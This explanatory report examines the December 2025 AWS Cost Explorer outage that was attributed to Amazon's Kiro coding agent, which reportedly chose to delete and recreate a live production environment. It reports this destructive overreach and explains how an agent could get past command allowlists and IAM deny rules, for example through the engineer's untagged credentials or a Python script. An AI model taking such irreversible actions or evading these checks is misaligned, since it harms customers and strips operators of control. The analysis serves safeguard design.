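# The December 2025 AWS outage attributed to Amazon's Kiro coding agent

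## What is Kiro, and how do engineers normally change live systems at AWS?

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows companies what they spend on Amazon's cloud, went down for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system, and that the agent had opted to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. Amazon confirmed the outage but blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions).

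Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud-computing business. It rents out servers, storage, databases and hundreds of other services over the internet, which other companies use to run their websites and internal systems. Engineers call the live systems that customers rely on "production", to distinguish them from copies used for development or testing. A service's environment is everything around it that it needs to run, such as servers, settings, data stores and permissions. If a production environment is deleted, the service stops until someone rebuilds the environment.

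### From suggesting code to running it

A coding agent works towards a goal that a person has set. It writes code, runs commands, and uses the output of each command to choose the next, until the job looks finished. A chatbot that suggests code only produces text, which doesn't affect any system until a programmer runs it. Both can use the same language model, but developers have connected the agent to tools that let it carry out the steps itself, so a mistake that would have been a bad suggestion in a chat window can become a change to a running system.

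Amazon moved from coding assistants to coding agents in stages, although Q Developer is usually described as an assistant and Kiro as an agent. Amazon's code-completion product, CodeWhisperer, became part of Amazon Q Developer on 30 April 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer rename*. Q Developer answered questions, diagnosed common errors and completed lines of code as the programmer typed. But AWS's *Amazon Q Developer is now generally available* (2024) also listed two early agents, one for developing software and one for upgrading old applications, and Amazon's press release was already advertising "multi-step planning".

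AWS released a preview of Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent, on 14 July 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). AWS pitched it as an alternative to "vibe coding", the habit of prompting a model repeatedly until something seems to work. According to Swaminathan and Singh, in *Introducing Kiro*, vibe coding leaves the model's assumptions undocumented. Kiro addresses this with a written specification, or spec. In their example, a developer with an online craft shop types "Add a review system for products". Kiro turns the sentence into written requirements, including edge cases such as what counts as a valid rating. It then drafts a technical design, with database layouts and data flows, from the approved requirements and the existing code. Finally, it breaks the design into an ordered list of tasks, each linked to a requirement. The developer can start the tasks one at a time and inspect the changes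 after each. Developers can also set up "hooks", which trigger the agent in the background on events such as saving a file.

This is a fairly careful way to build a feature, but every example in the launch post is about writing application code, which is a different job from rebuilding the environment of a live service. The process was also optional. In the preview, users could approve each change by hand or turn on what Kiro's site calls "Autopilot mode for hands-off execution".

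In November 2025 AWS made Kiro generally available and added a version for the terminal, a text window where engineers type commands. According to Swaminathan and Ilinca's *Kiro is generally available*, the agent can read and write files, run commands, and call APIs, the interfaces programs use to send instructions to each other. Engineers can create, alter or delete nearly everything in AWS by command or API call, so an agent in a terminal, given the right permissions, can operate infrastructure as well as write software. On 2 December, about two weeks before the outage, AWS introduced another product, the "Kiro autonomous agent", on Kiro's blog. In its statement on the outage, Amazon did not say which version the engineers were using or whether they had written a spec.

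By then, Amazon was encouraging its own engineers to use Kiro. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) described an internal memo in which two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis of AWS and Dave Treadwell of Amazon's e-commerce side, made Kiro "our recommended AI-native development tool for Amazon". The company would keep supporting the tools already in use but did not plan to add more from outside. Kiro ran largely on models from Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested about $8 billion. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* (2026), Q Developer's editor plugins and paid plans end in April 2027, and customers are to move to Kiro.

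### Cost Explorer and the China regions

Cost Explorer graphs a customer's spending. In most of the world it covers the last 13 months and forecasts the next 18, according to AWS's documentation. It also recommends where a customer could save by committing to capacity in advance. Customers' own programs can query it for one cent per request. When it is down, finance teams cannot open their charts and automated cost reports fail, but customers' websites and databases keep running.

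That does not seem a grave loss. Cost Explorer refreshes its figures at least once every 24 hours, so a customer watching for runaway spending would have missed about one update in 13 hours. Cost Explorer also uses the same data as AWS's detailed billing reports, and AWS China's *Billing and Payment* lists separate network addresses for those reports and for Budgets, the service that warns customers when they overspend. If Cost Explorer was the only service affected, as Amazon maintains, both should have kept working.

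AWS divides its data centres into regions, 39 of them at the time of Amazon's statement, and each region into Availability Zones, which are separate groups of data centres meant not to fail together. *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (All Things Distributed, 2018) recounts that, early in the design of its second region, in Ireland, AWS considered joining the regions into one seamless network with a single worldwide version of its storage service. It rejected the idea because errors could then spread from region to region. Keeping regions separate limits what engineers call the blast radius, the amount that breaks when a single change goes wrong.

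AWS's two regions in mainland China are more separate from the rest of AWS than its other regions are. Local companies operate both, with Sinnet running Beijing and NWCD running Ningxia, according to AWS China's *Amazon Web Services China Regions*. Customers sign their contracts with those companies and need a separate Chinese account. AWS supplies "technology, guidance, and expertise", according to its *Application Deployment Strategies on Amazon Web Services in China*. Under this arrangement, an outsider can't be sure who does which part of the daily work on a service like Cost Explorer.

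AWS's *Partitions* explains that the two China regions also share an independent identity and access system, and that credentials from outside those regions do not work inside them. If the environment Kiro deleted was in one of those regions, the agent was using credentials valid in China, because an engineer's everyday credentials for the rest of AWS would not have worked.

Amazon's statement doesn't name the affected region, but it was probably Ningxia. AWS China's *Amazon Cost Management is now available in Amazon Web Services China* (2020) offered Cost Explorer to customers of both the Beijing and Ningxia regions from servers in Ningxia, and the current documentation still lists a single address for it, also in Ningxia. If the failure was there, customers in Beijing lost the tool too. "One of our 39 Geographic Regions" would then be correct for where the failure happened, but customers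 in two regions would have noticed it.

### How a change normally reaches production

Amazon used to release software slowly and mostly by hand. AWS's *Going faster with continuous delivery* reports that when Amazon measured the process, a change took an average of 16 days to get from an engineer's finished code to production. For almost 14 of those days, it was waiting for someone to start a build, test or release. Amazon responded by using pipelines, automated sequences of steps that carry each change to customers and stop if something looks wrong. Clare Liguori, a principal engineer at AWS, gave the fullest public account of an Amazon pipeline in a June 2020 article, which AWS (2021) reprinted in its comments to NIST, the US standards agency.

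To raise the number of requests a service will accept per second, for example, an engineer edits a file and submits the edit. Program code, settings, and templates describing the service's servers each have their own pipeline, but the safety checks are much the same because a bad setting can hurt customers as much as bad code.

Another member of her team must then read and approve the change. Amazon calls this two-person approval or peer review, and the pipeline blocks any change that lacks it. The reviewer considers whether the change is correct, whether it has enough tests, whether the team's monitoring would catch a problem, and whether the team could safely undo it. After this review, no one has to look at the change again.

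Next the pipeline builds the software and tests it, first in isolation and then in test environments named alpha, beta and gamma. Gamma copies production as closely as possible, including its alarms, and runs in several regions in case the regions differ.

The pipeline releases a change to production in stages. In each location, the new version goes first to "one box", a single machine or its equivalent, which typically handles at most a tenth of the requests. If that goes well, the pipeline updates the remaining machines in batches, usually no more than a third at once. It starts with one Availability Zone in a quiet region, works through that region zone by zone, and then moves on to a busy one. After that it speeds up. In Liguori's example, it deploys to three regions together, then to as many as twelve, then to the rest. Because some faults take hours to show, the pipeline typically waits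 at least an hour after each one-box stage and at least twelve hours after the first region. A change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

During a release, alarms monitor error rates, response times and machine health. If one goes off, the system automatically restores the previous version, often starting before the on-call engineer has responded to the page. Teams also set pipelines not to release at night or at weekends, and many rule out Fridays, so that people are available if the automatic rollback is not enough.

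Some releases are treated differently. An urgent fix can go faster, though it still passes through every step and needs scrutiny from very senior engineers. Teams can override an alarm that is blocking a release, and some have temporary or permanent exemptions from company-wide checks. Both articles are AWS's own descriptions of its best practice, so they don't show what every team does. The core of the process seems to have lasted. AWS's *Implement change*, part of its current guidance to customers, still lists not changing several Availability Zones at once among AWS's most important rules for its own releases.

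### Changing production directly

An engineer can also skip the pipeline and give a live system a command directly. To do so, she takes on a role, and AWS checks each of her requests against that role's permissions. If she asks to delete a server and the permissions allow it, AWS deletes the server. Programs, including coding agents, can take on roles in the same way.

Such commands go to the control plane, the part of a system that configures and directs the rest. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* distinguishes it from the data plane, which does the service's everyday work. For example, reading a stored file uses the data plane, while creating or deleting the storage that holds it uses the control plane. "Delete and recreate the environment" is therefore a series of control-plane actions, and an error at that level can take down everything that depends on it.

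Almost none of the pipeline's protections apply to a direct command. The command bypasses the pipeline, so the pipeline's requirement for a colleague's approval doesn't apply, and the command isn't rehearsed in gamma or tried on one box first. Automatic rollback reinstalls the previous version of the software, which is little help when the machines and data stores are gone.

In the same comments to NIST, AWS urged government agencies to limit people's direct access to their systems as far as possible, to have them work through tools that permit only a minimum of operations, and to keep removing unused permissions. For emergencies it recommended "break-glass" access, which has extra hurdles, closer monitoring and a time limit. Amazon attributed the December outage to a misconfigured role, which suggests that direct access was involved. Amazon's later decision to require peer review for production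 access also suggests this, and that a second person's approval had not been required for such access before.

After a failure, engineers write a postmortem, a review of what broke and why. Amazon calls its version a Correction of Error, or COE. The company has used it for more than two decades and says it reviews incidents this way whether or not they affected customers, to fix weaknesses before they do more harm. AWS wrote an internal report on the December outage. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS never released the report, and the Financial Times based its account on four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

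## What happened in December 2025, and was there a second incident?

Amazon and the Financial Times' sources agree that Cost Explorer failed in mainland China in December 2025 while AWS engineers were using an AI tool. They disagree about the cause and about whether AWS had another outage of the same kind. Outsiders have little evidence beyond these two accounts. The FT did not name its sources, and Amazon had an interest in defending Kiro because it sells the product.

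The FT published its article on Thursday 19 February 2026, US time, though sources differ on the date. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* says it appeared late that Thursday, and PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* dates AWS's reply, in a Reuters story, to the same day. In its own rebuttal, which GeekWire dates to Friday afternoon, Amazon complained of the FT's reporting "yesterday". The Reuters copy in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, dates the FT's report to Friday, probably because late Thursday evening in the US is already Friday in London and Hong Kong.

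### What each side confirms

The 13-hour figure comes from the FT's four sources, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not say how long it lasted. It did not dispute the figure in a blog post written to correct the FT's article, so 13 hours is probably about right. The sources placed the outage in mid-December without naming a day. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists 15 December, which its editors mark as approximate.

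The claim that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" comes only from the four sources. Amazon conceded that AI tools had some part in the event when it called their involvement "a coincidence". TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion in its statement.

The origin of the quoted words is also unclear. They could be one source's summary, a line from the internal postmortem, or text that Kiro generated while it worked. They describe only a plan, but it is a fairly safe inference that Kiro carried it out, because a plan alone would not have taken Cost Explorer down.

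Amazon employees also told the FT that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, although they normally would have. Amazon does not seem to have contested this. "Normally" probably refers to changes that go through a pipeline, since Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only afterwards.

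An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that "an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected", a detail the sources had not given. The FT referred to more than one engineer, but the two accounts are consistent if several people were working on the problem and one of them held the role. Amazon concluded from the role that the outage was user error, which is a claim about cause and doesn't change the sequence of events.

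Amazon is the main source on how far the outage spread, and it described the location in three ways. It told the FT that the outage affected a single service in parts of China. Its statement to CRN, quoted in *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, placed the outage in "one of our two Regions in Mainland China". Its blog post described the location as "one of our 39 Geographic Regions" and didn't mention China. All three descriptions can be true, but the last makes the outage sound smallest.

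The internal postmortem gives some support to Amazon's claim that the outage affected "a single service". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the FT reported that the postmortem covered an outage of AWS cost management features. That could mean Cost Explorer alone, or Cost Explorer and a related service such as Budgets, but either way it rules out a broad failure of AWS. Neither The Decoder nor Techzine attributes anything about Kiro's actions to the postmortem, so it cannot count as a second source for the deletion.

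Amazon also said that it "did not receive any customer inquiries regarding the interruption". Nobody has contradicted this, and only Amazon could know. It is weaker evidence of a small impact than it may seem, partly because Amazon did not say what time the outage began. If Cost Explorer failed at seven in the evening in China, it was back by eight the next morning, before most finance departments had opened. Customers might also have complained first to the local operators, and Amazon's statement may not cover inquiries made to those companies. Some customers who find a billing chart missing will wait and try again the next day.

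### Comparison with the October 2025 outage

AWS had a far more serious outage in October, two months earlier, that lasted only slightly longer than the December one. News reports that compare the two usually round the October outage to 15 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* lists it as lasting from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 pm the next day, or 14 hours and 32 minutes.

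The October outage began in Northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs reach DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and network addresses. AWS updates DynamoDB's DNS entries automatically. One program writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program apply them. The copies work independently so that one can fail without harm.

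That night one of the copies ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's entry that check was out of date, and it overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another copy, which had just applied the newest plan and was clearing away old ones, then deleted the old plan that had just gone live. This left DynamoDB's entry empty, and the automation could not repair it, so engineers had to do it manually.

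Engineers restored the entry in under three hours and spent most of the remaining time dealing with the consequences. The system that manages AWS's physical servers relies on DynamoDB and had lost its record of which servers it could use. When DynamoDB came back, that system tried to re-register so many servers at once that registrations expired before it could finish them. Engineers had no established procedure for recovering it. New virtual servers failed to start, or started without a working network connection. Load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, then began removing healthy machines that were failing health checks. Some customers could not sign in to AWS even in other regions.

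The October outage disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, and Reuters added Reddit and Roblox. By Amazon's account, the December outage kept some companies in China from using Cost Explorer, a tool for viewing their AWS spending. The two outages were within two hours of each other in length, so length is a poor measure of an outage's impact. The October outage did more damage because so much else depended on DynamoDB, while hardly anything depends on Cost Explorer.

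In each case, automation deleted something that a live service needed. A timing bug in conventional software caused the October outage, and AWS did not blame an AI agent for it.

### What is not public

AWS published an almost minute-by-minute account of the October outage but nothing comparable about December. This is its usual practice. AWS promises a public summary only when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact" and also meets a technical test, such as the failure of a significant share of a service's infrastructure. It lists 18 summaries since April 2011, a little over one a year. The Cost Explorer outage in China might have passed the technical test, but it would be hard to call its impact broad, so the missing summary isn't a sign that Amazon was hiding something. Without a summary, though, nobody outside the company can check either side's account, and Amazon's response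 to the FT, which The Stack counted at 252 words, added little detail.

The biggest gap is what the engineers asked Kiro to do. The FT's sources spoke of "certain changes", and a senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue". That could describe anything from a wrong setting to a service that was already failing. If Cost Explorer was working normally when the engineers started Kiro, deleting its environment was far out of proportion to the task. If it was already broken and hard to repair, a human engineer might also have considered rebuilding it, and the original fault might account for some of the 13-hour outage.

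Amazon also has not said what Kiro deleted. If it was a few servers that held no data of their own, engineers could have replaced them from a template in minutes. Data stores, or settings that had accumulated over years, would have been much harder to restore. Amazon has not said whether anyone lost data. Cost Explorer draws on billing records that AWS also uses elsewhere, so those records probably survived, but that is a guess based on how the product works.

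The length of the recovery is therefore hard to interpret. Engineers may have needed 13 hours to reload a large amount of billing data, or to reconstruct settings that nobody had written down. They may also have been slow to notice the deletion, or had to involve the Chinese operator. It isn't known whether Kiro attempted the "recreate" half of its plan and failed, or people took over as soon as they discovered the deletion.

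Amazon stressed that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default, but it did not say whether that setting was on in December, which matters a great deal to the argument about blame. If it was on, someone presumably approved the deletion, perhaps without reading it closely. If an engineer had switched it off, Kiro could have acted with nobody watching. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests the setting was off, but the employee was describing two incidents at once and did not mention the setting.

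### Details that later accounts added

Writers who retold the story filled some of these gaps themselves. The most detailed version comes from Docker, a software company that sells isolated environments for running coding agents. Docker says an AWS engineer asked Kiro for help with "a small bug" in Cost Explorer. It gives the wording of the request, names the region as "cn-northwest", and says Kiro compared three possible fixes before choosing the most drastic. It also says the deletion took seconds and recovery took nearly all of the 13 hours.

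Docker cites no source for any of this, and the FT's account, as relayed by Techzine and The Decoder, includes neither a bug nor a prompt. The "small bug" looks like an embellishment of the senior employee's "issue", and it makes the agent's choice seem absurd from the start. A few paragraphs later, Docker describes the problem as a misconfiguration instead. The region code is plausible because it points to Ningxia, but anyone could have worked that out from AWS's documentation.

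Docker also says the December investigation described a "trend of incidents", but Fortune (2026) links that phrase to internal documents for a March meeting that followed failures on Amazon's shopping site.

Corey Quinn advises companies on their AWS bills and writes a newsletter about AWS. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, wrote that Kiro had carried out a "CloudFormation teardown-and-replace". CloudFormation is AWS's tool for building an environment from a template, and engineers can also use it to delete one, so this is a reasonable guess at how Kiro did it. But Quinn presents it as fact and gives no source.

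His other addition is better supported. He complained that Amazon had mentioned only one of 39 regions, when Cost Explorer had gone down for an entire partition, meaning both China regions. If the failure was in Ningxia, he is probably right.

Some news coverage changed smaller details of the FT's account. Gizmodo reported that Kiro was working autonomously when it came across an issue, whereas the FT's sources said that engineers had let it make changes. The Stack described Kiro as "pushing code to production", which would be a different kind of failure, since "delete and recreate" sounds much more like commands given directly to the control plane. The AI Incident Database describes Kiro as deleting and recreating "part of" the environment, a qualification missing from the words the FT quoted.

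### The second incident

The FT's article was about two outages. Several Amazon employees told the newspaper that December was the second time in recent months that one of the company's AI tools had been at the centre of a disruption. According to Techzine, three of them said the other case involved Amazon Q Developer. Techzine also makes clear that this case, which people discuss as the "second incident", happened before the December outage.

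The senior AWS employee said, "We've already seen at least two production outages," and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". In the second incident, as in December, the engineers reportedly needed no second approval. The coverage reports no date or duration from the employees, and nobody has publicly named the system that failed.

Other outlets soon reported these details less accurately. The Reuters story in The Standard dated both outages to December, although the senior employee had referred to the past few months. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* went further and said the FT had blamed Kiro for both.

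Amazon's position on the incident, or at least its wording, changed over about a day. In its reply to the FT, included in the original article, Amazon treated both cases as real. It said that both were user error, not AI error, and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". That wording left open the possibility that something inside AWS had broken without customers seeing it.

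The statement AWS then sent to other outlets described only the Cost Explorer outage. But TechRadar, Techzine and The Decoder all quote it as saying that AWS had added safeguards "following these events". The plural may be left over from the earlier acknowledgement or may just be loose drafting, so it is weak evidence of a second incident.

The blog post followed on Friday afternoon. GeekWire observed that most of it restated what Amazon had already told the FT. It added a sentence about the other incident: "The Financial Times' claim that a second event impacted AWS is entirely false." Amazon was denying only that a second event had affected AWS, though a quick reader could easily take the sentence to mean that no second event had happened. After GeekWire published its story, a spokesperson told the site that the event had taken place in a part of Amazon outside AWS, and that the FT was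 wrong on this point.

Nearly all of these statements could be true together if engineers in another part of Amazon, such as its shopping business, let Q Developer work on a problem and a production system there went down. The three employees would be right about the tool, and the senior employee would be right about two production outages if "we" meant Amazon as a whole. Amazon would be right that no customer-facing AWS service was affected and that AWS had no second event. Only the FT's description of the incident as an AWS outage would be wrong.

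If the failure was in an internal AWS system, Amazon's first reply would still be accurate, but the blog post and the spokesperson's explanation would be false. Two things weakly suggest that it was. The person who said "we" worked for AWS. And if Amazon knew from the start that the incident had happened in another business, telling the FT would have been a much simpler defence than the one it chose.

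On the other hand, a large company can take a day to find out which of its teams a reporter is asking about. The spokesperson's explanation to GeekWire was specific, and many Amazon employees would have known if it was untrue. There was almost certainly a second incident, because Amazon itself discussed it with both the FT and GeekWire. Amazon and the FT's unnamed sources disagree about whether it happened inside AWS, and the only evidence is their conflicting accounts. Amazon could settle the matter by naming the system.

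## How can a coding agent delete a live system, and what would stop it?

Amazon hasn't published the commands that Kiro ran in December. But AWS's product documentation is detailed enough to work out how an agent with an engineer's access could delete a live service, and which settings would have prevented it.

### From a fault to a deletion

On SE Radio (2026), Clare Liguori, who has worked on Strands, AWS's software kit for building agents, described an agent as a model, a set of tools and a prompt. The model is a language model, which can only produce text. The tools are ordinary programs that read a file, search a log or run a command, and the prompt holds the instructions.

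A program around the model runs these parts in a loop. Suppose an engineer tells an agent that a service's charts have stopped loading and asks it to fix them. The program sends the model this request and a list of available tools. The model writes a command to check the state of the service's environment. The program runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. The model might conclude from the error log that the last update failed halfway, and write a command to repeat it. If that fails too, the program sends the error message back to the model, which tries something else. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer instead of a command, or someone stops it.

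The model has only the text it is given. If that text doesn't show that customers depend on the environment, or that a database has no recent backup, the model's commands can't take those facts into account, though an engineer on the team would probably know them. The loop also handles a deletion the same way as a status check, because both are text commands for the program to run. The commands for deleting an abandoned test environment and for deleting production differ only in the name at the end.

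*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), the original Financial Times article, reported that Kiro had "determined that the best course of action" was to delete and recreate the environment. The deletion would have required only a model that wrote a plan containing a delete command and a program that ran the command.

### Why deleting and rebuilding can seem reasonable

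Quinn thought Kiro had used CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds an environment from a template, which is a text file listing the servers, databases and permissions the environment needs. CloudFormation builds everything in the template as a group called a stack, and one command deletes the whole stack. If the template is complete and the stack holds nothing of value, the environment is disposable, and replacing it can be quicker than finding out what is wrong with it.

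This is standard advice. HashiCorp's *Create immutable infrastructure* recommends infrastructure that is "never modified—only replaced", and HashiCorp's tool Terraform destroys and recreates resources when their description changes. AWS's *REL08-BP04 Deploy using immutable infrastructure* gives similar advice. Servers repaired by hand gradually stop matching the template and each other, whereas a fresh copy starts from a state that engineers have already tested.

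When CloudFormation fails to create a stack, it normally undoes its work and leaves behind a stack that nobody can update. An engineer has to delete that stack and start again, which does no harm because it never worked. When a later update fails, the stack may have served customers for years, and CloudFormation normally returns it to its previous state, after which engineers can update it again. The two statuses have similar names, ROLLBACK_COMPLETE for the failed creation and UPDATE_ROLLBACK_COMPLETE for the failed update, and answers on technical forums sometimes suggest deletion for the second one too, at least if the stack is new and unused. A language model trained on such answers could easily repeat the advice without that condition, and a coding agent that followed it could delete a live system. Nobody has reported that this happened in December.

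The order of the steps also matters. AWS recommends that engineers build the new resources alongside the old ones, test them automatically, and then move customers across gradually. The old version keeps running, so engineers can send customers back to it if something goes wrong. The plan attributed to Kiro puts the deletion first. If Kiro followed that order, Cost Explorer had no working version to return to and would have gone down even if the rebuild had gone perfectly.

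Some resources must have unique names, so the old copy may have to be deleted before the new one is created. AWS also warns that stacks built from one template in different regions can end up sharing a named role, so deleting the role along with one stack damages the others.

Losing data is the more common problem. Unless engineers specify otherwise, CloudFormation deletes most resources when it deletes their stack, although some databases have a different default. Rebuilding from the template produces a database with the right settings but no contents, so engineers have to restore the data from a backup or recompute it from other records.

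Deleting a stack can take minutes, while rebuilding it can take hours. A person or agent sends one command, and CloudFormation deletes the stack's contents. Some resources, such as databases, take longer to delete, according to AWS, but nobody has to make decisions along the way. To rebuild, engineers have to create the resources in the right order, reload the data, and find any settings that a colleague changed by hand and never added to the template. Other services may need the new addresses, or permission to use the new resources. Then someone has to test everything before customers return, and one missing password or setting can delay the whole process.

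Deletion can also fail after parts of the environment are already gone, because CloudFormation can't delete a storage bucket that still has files in it. AWS advises users to empty the bucket and run the deletion again. An agent that receives this error might simply follow that advice, whereas an engineer might wonder why a supposedly disposable environment contained files.

### Kiro's requests for confirmation

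Kiro may ask the engineer to confirm a command like this before AWS checks the role's permissions. The two checks are independent, and Kiro's runs on the engineer's computer, where the engineer can relax it.

The available documentation mostly describes Kiro as it was in 2026, so the engineers may have had somewhat different settings in December 2025. According to AWS's *Privacy and security*, updated in August 2026, Kiro's code editor has two modes. In Autopilot, the default, Kiro changes files without waiting for approval. In Supervised mode, it also changes files immediately, but then shows the changes to the user and restores the old files if the user rejects them. The agent has the same abilities in both modes. In an earlier version of the page, AWS warned that Supervised mode is "a code review workflow, not a security control".

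In either mode, Kiro asks before it runs any command, including one that deletes a stack, unless the user has added that command to a list of trusted ones. According to Kiro's documentation, the user can then choose Modify, Reject, Run, or "Run and Trust", which also stops Kiro from asking about similar commands in future. According to AWS's *Autopilot*, Kiro's undo button restores files on the user's own computer, so it can't bring back a deleted database in a data centre.

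Amazon's claim that Kiro asks for authorization before "any action" by default is therefore too broad for the 2026 editor, which edits files without asking. The claim is accurate for commands, which are probably what mattered in December. An Amazon spokesperson also told The Stack that "users need to configure which actions Kiro can take", so protection depends heavily on how carefully users do this.

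Users could easily trust more commands than they intended. In the version documented in August 2026, Kiro checked only whether a command began with a trusted pattern. An engineer investigating a fault might tire of approving `aws cloudformation describe-stacks`, which only displays information, and trust `aws cloudformation *` instead. That pattern also covers `aws cloudformation delete-stack`. Even the narrower `aws cloudformation describe*` would have matched a line that described a stack and then deleted it, because Kiro treated several commands on one line as a single piece of text. A user could also enter a single asterisk to trust every command, and AWS documented an option in Kiro's terminal version that let the model use any tool without confirmation.

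AWS has since tightened Kiro's permission checks. AWS's *Permissions*, updated in November 2026, describes rules that allow an action, deny it, or make Kiro ask. Kiro now splits a line into its separate commands and checks each one, and a deny rule overrides any rule that allows the same action. A user can therefore forbid `aws cloudformation delete-stack*`. But the rule matches text in the command, and a short Python script can send AWS the same request without that text appearing on the command line. Kiro would normally ask before running the script, but not if the user had already allowed all Python commands.

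AWS has also added a mode called "Approve for me", which reduces the number of prompts users have to answer. In this mode, a model judges the actions that no rule covers. It approves those it classes as safe, blocks those it classes as unsafe, and refers doubtful ones to the user. AWS tells users to keep deny rules for anything they never want to happen. For programs that start Kiro sessions automatically, a preset allows nearly everything and is meant for environments that will be discarded after the run.

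### Permissions an agent inherits

Kiro's editor and terminal versions run on the engineer's computer and can use the AWS credentials stored there. AWS writes in its security guidance for agents that developers often let agents use the developers' own administrator credentials, shared development roles or even production roles. Amazon did much the same, according to its employees.

These roles tend to be broad because companies rely on the people who hold them to be careful. An engineer may have permission to delete every storage bucket in an account but never do it, because she knows which ones matter. An agent using her role has the same permission but lacks that knowledge, and it can send thousands of requests in seconds. AWS advises customers to assume that an agent might use any permission it has, whatever its task. In AWS's example, an agent looking for ways to cut storage costs wrongly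 concludes that nobody uses some production data and deletes it. AWS's permission system would let those requests through because the role allows them.

A role can also let someone do more than its listed permissions suggest. By default, CloudFormation acts with the permissions of whoever gave the command, according to AWS's *Service roles for CloudFormation*, so deleting a stack that contains a database also requires permission to delete the database. But a team can attach a separate "service role" to the stack, which CloudFormation then uses for all operations on that stack. AWS warns that other people who are allowed to operate the stack can use the service role too. An engineer whose own role doesn't include permission to delete databases could therefore still delete one by deleting its stack.

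The role in December was broader than Amazon expected, possibly because of a service role or a wildcard in a permission rule. Wildcards are probably the more common cause.

### An illustration in AWS's permission rules

The example below is invented, because Amazon has not released the real configuration. A team keeps its live service in a stack called `charts-prod`, in the same account as several test stacks. It creates a role so that engineers can manage the test stacks, and gives the role this rule:

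```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "cloudformation:DescribeStacks",
    "cloudformation:UpdateStack",
    "cloudformation:DeleteStack"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The mistake is the asterisk in the last line. It means every stack in the account, so the role also covers `charts-prod`. If the stack has a service role that can delete its contents, the deletion depends only on whether AWS accepts the command.

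An engineer starts an agent under this role, and the agent asks AWS to delete `charts-prod`. The order of AWS's checks comes from AWS's *How Amazon enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access*, slightly simplified here:

1. AWS starts from the assumption that it will refuse the request. It searches all the policies that apply for a rule that denies the action, and finds none.
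2. If the company has set organization-wide limits, AWS checks that they permit the action. In this example they do.
3. AWS looks for a rule in the role's own policies that allows the action, and finds the one above.
4. AWS checks for a permissions boundary, which caps what a role can ever do, and for a session policy, which narrows the role for one session. The team has set neither, so AWS accepts the request.

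None of these checks depends on whether a person or an agent sent the request. The team now adds a second rule, adapted from AWS's guidance:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "cloudformation:UpdateStack",
    "cloudformation:DeleteStack"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalTag/AccessType": "AI"
    }
  }
}
```

The condition refers to a tag, a label that the team's software attaches whenever it starts a session for an agent. When the agent sends its request again from a tagged session, AWS finds the deny rule in step 1 and refuses. That decision is final, so the rule that allows deletion has no effect. The engineer's own session has no tag, so if she sends the same request, the deny rule does not apply, and AWS continues to step 3 and deletes the stack.

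The team could also have given the agent a role with no rule about deletion. AWS would refuse the request then too, because no rule allowed it. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* explains why the deny rule is stronger. It would still block deletion if a colleague later gave the role a broad permission that would otherwise allow it.

The deny rule includes updates because an update can delete resources. If someone removes a database from the template and then updates the stack, CloudFormation normally deletes the database. AWS's sample rule for protecting a production stack blocks both stack updates and stack deletions for everyone.

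The agent could still get around the team's rule in two ways. If the engineer's ordinary credentials are on the same computer, the agent can run a command with those, and the request will carry no tag. The rule also covers only actions on stacks, so if another policy let the role delete databases directly, the agent could delete the one behind `charts-prod` without touching the stack.

### How far other limits would have helped

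Read-only access would have been the surest protection. AWS maintains a policy called ReadOnlyAccess, which a team can apply to a session so that even an administrator's role can inspect an environment but not change it. Software that starts its own sessions can apply the policy for each task, but Kiro's users have to choose a suitably narrow role before they start. With such a role, Kiro could still have recommended deleting the environment, but an engineer would have had to run the command herself from her own terminal. However, a read-only agent can't repair anything, and the engineers apparently wanted a repair.

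Short-lived credentials would have done much less. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends that an agent's credentials expire after 15 to 60 minutes. Expiry helps if someone steals the credentials, but an agent can send a delete command in a second. AWS also suggests restricting agents to certain regions, times of day or labelled resources. Those restrictions would not have helped if the environment Kiro deleted was the one it was supposed to fix, because the engineers would have had to give Kiro access to it.

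Restricting which actions Kiro could take would have worked better. A role that could restart servers and change settings, but not delete anything, would still have let Kiro attempt many repairs. AWS also describes "just-in-time" access, in which a person or an automated workflow grants an extra permission for a single operation and then withdraws it. Kiro would have needed such a grant to delete the environment, and the unexpected request would have been a clear warning, although an automated workflow that approved every request would not have stopped the deletion.

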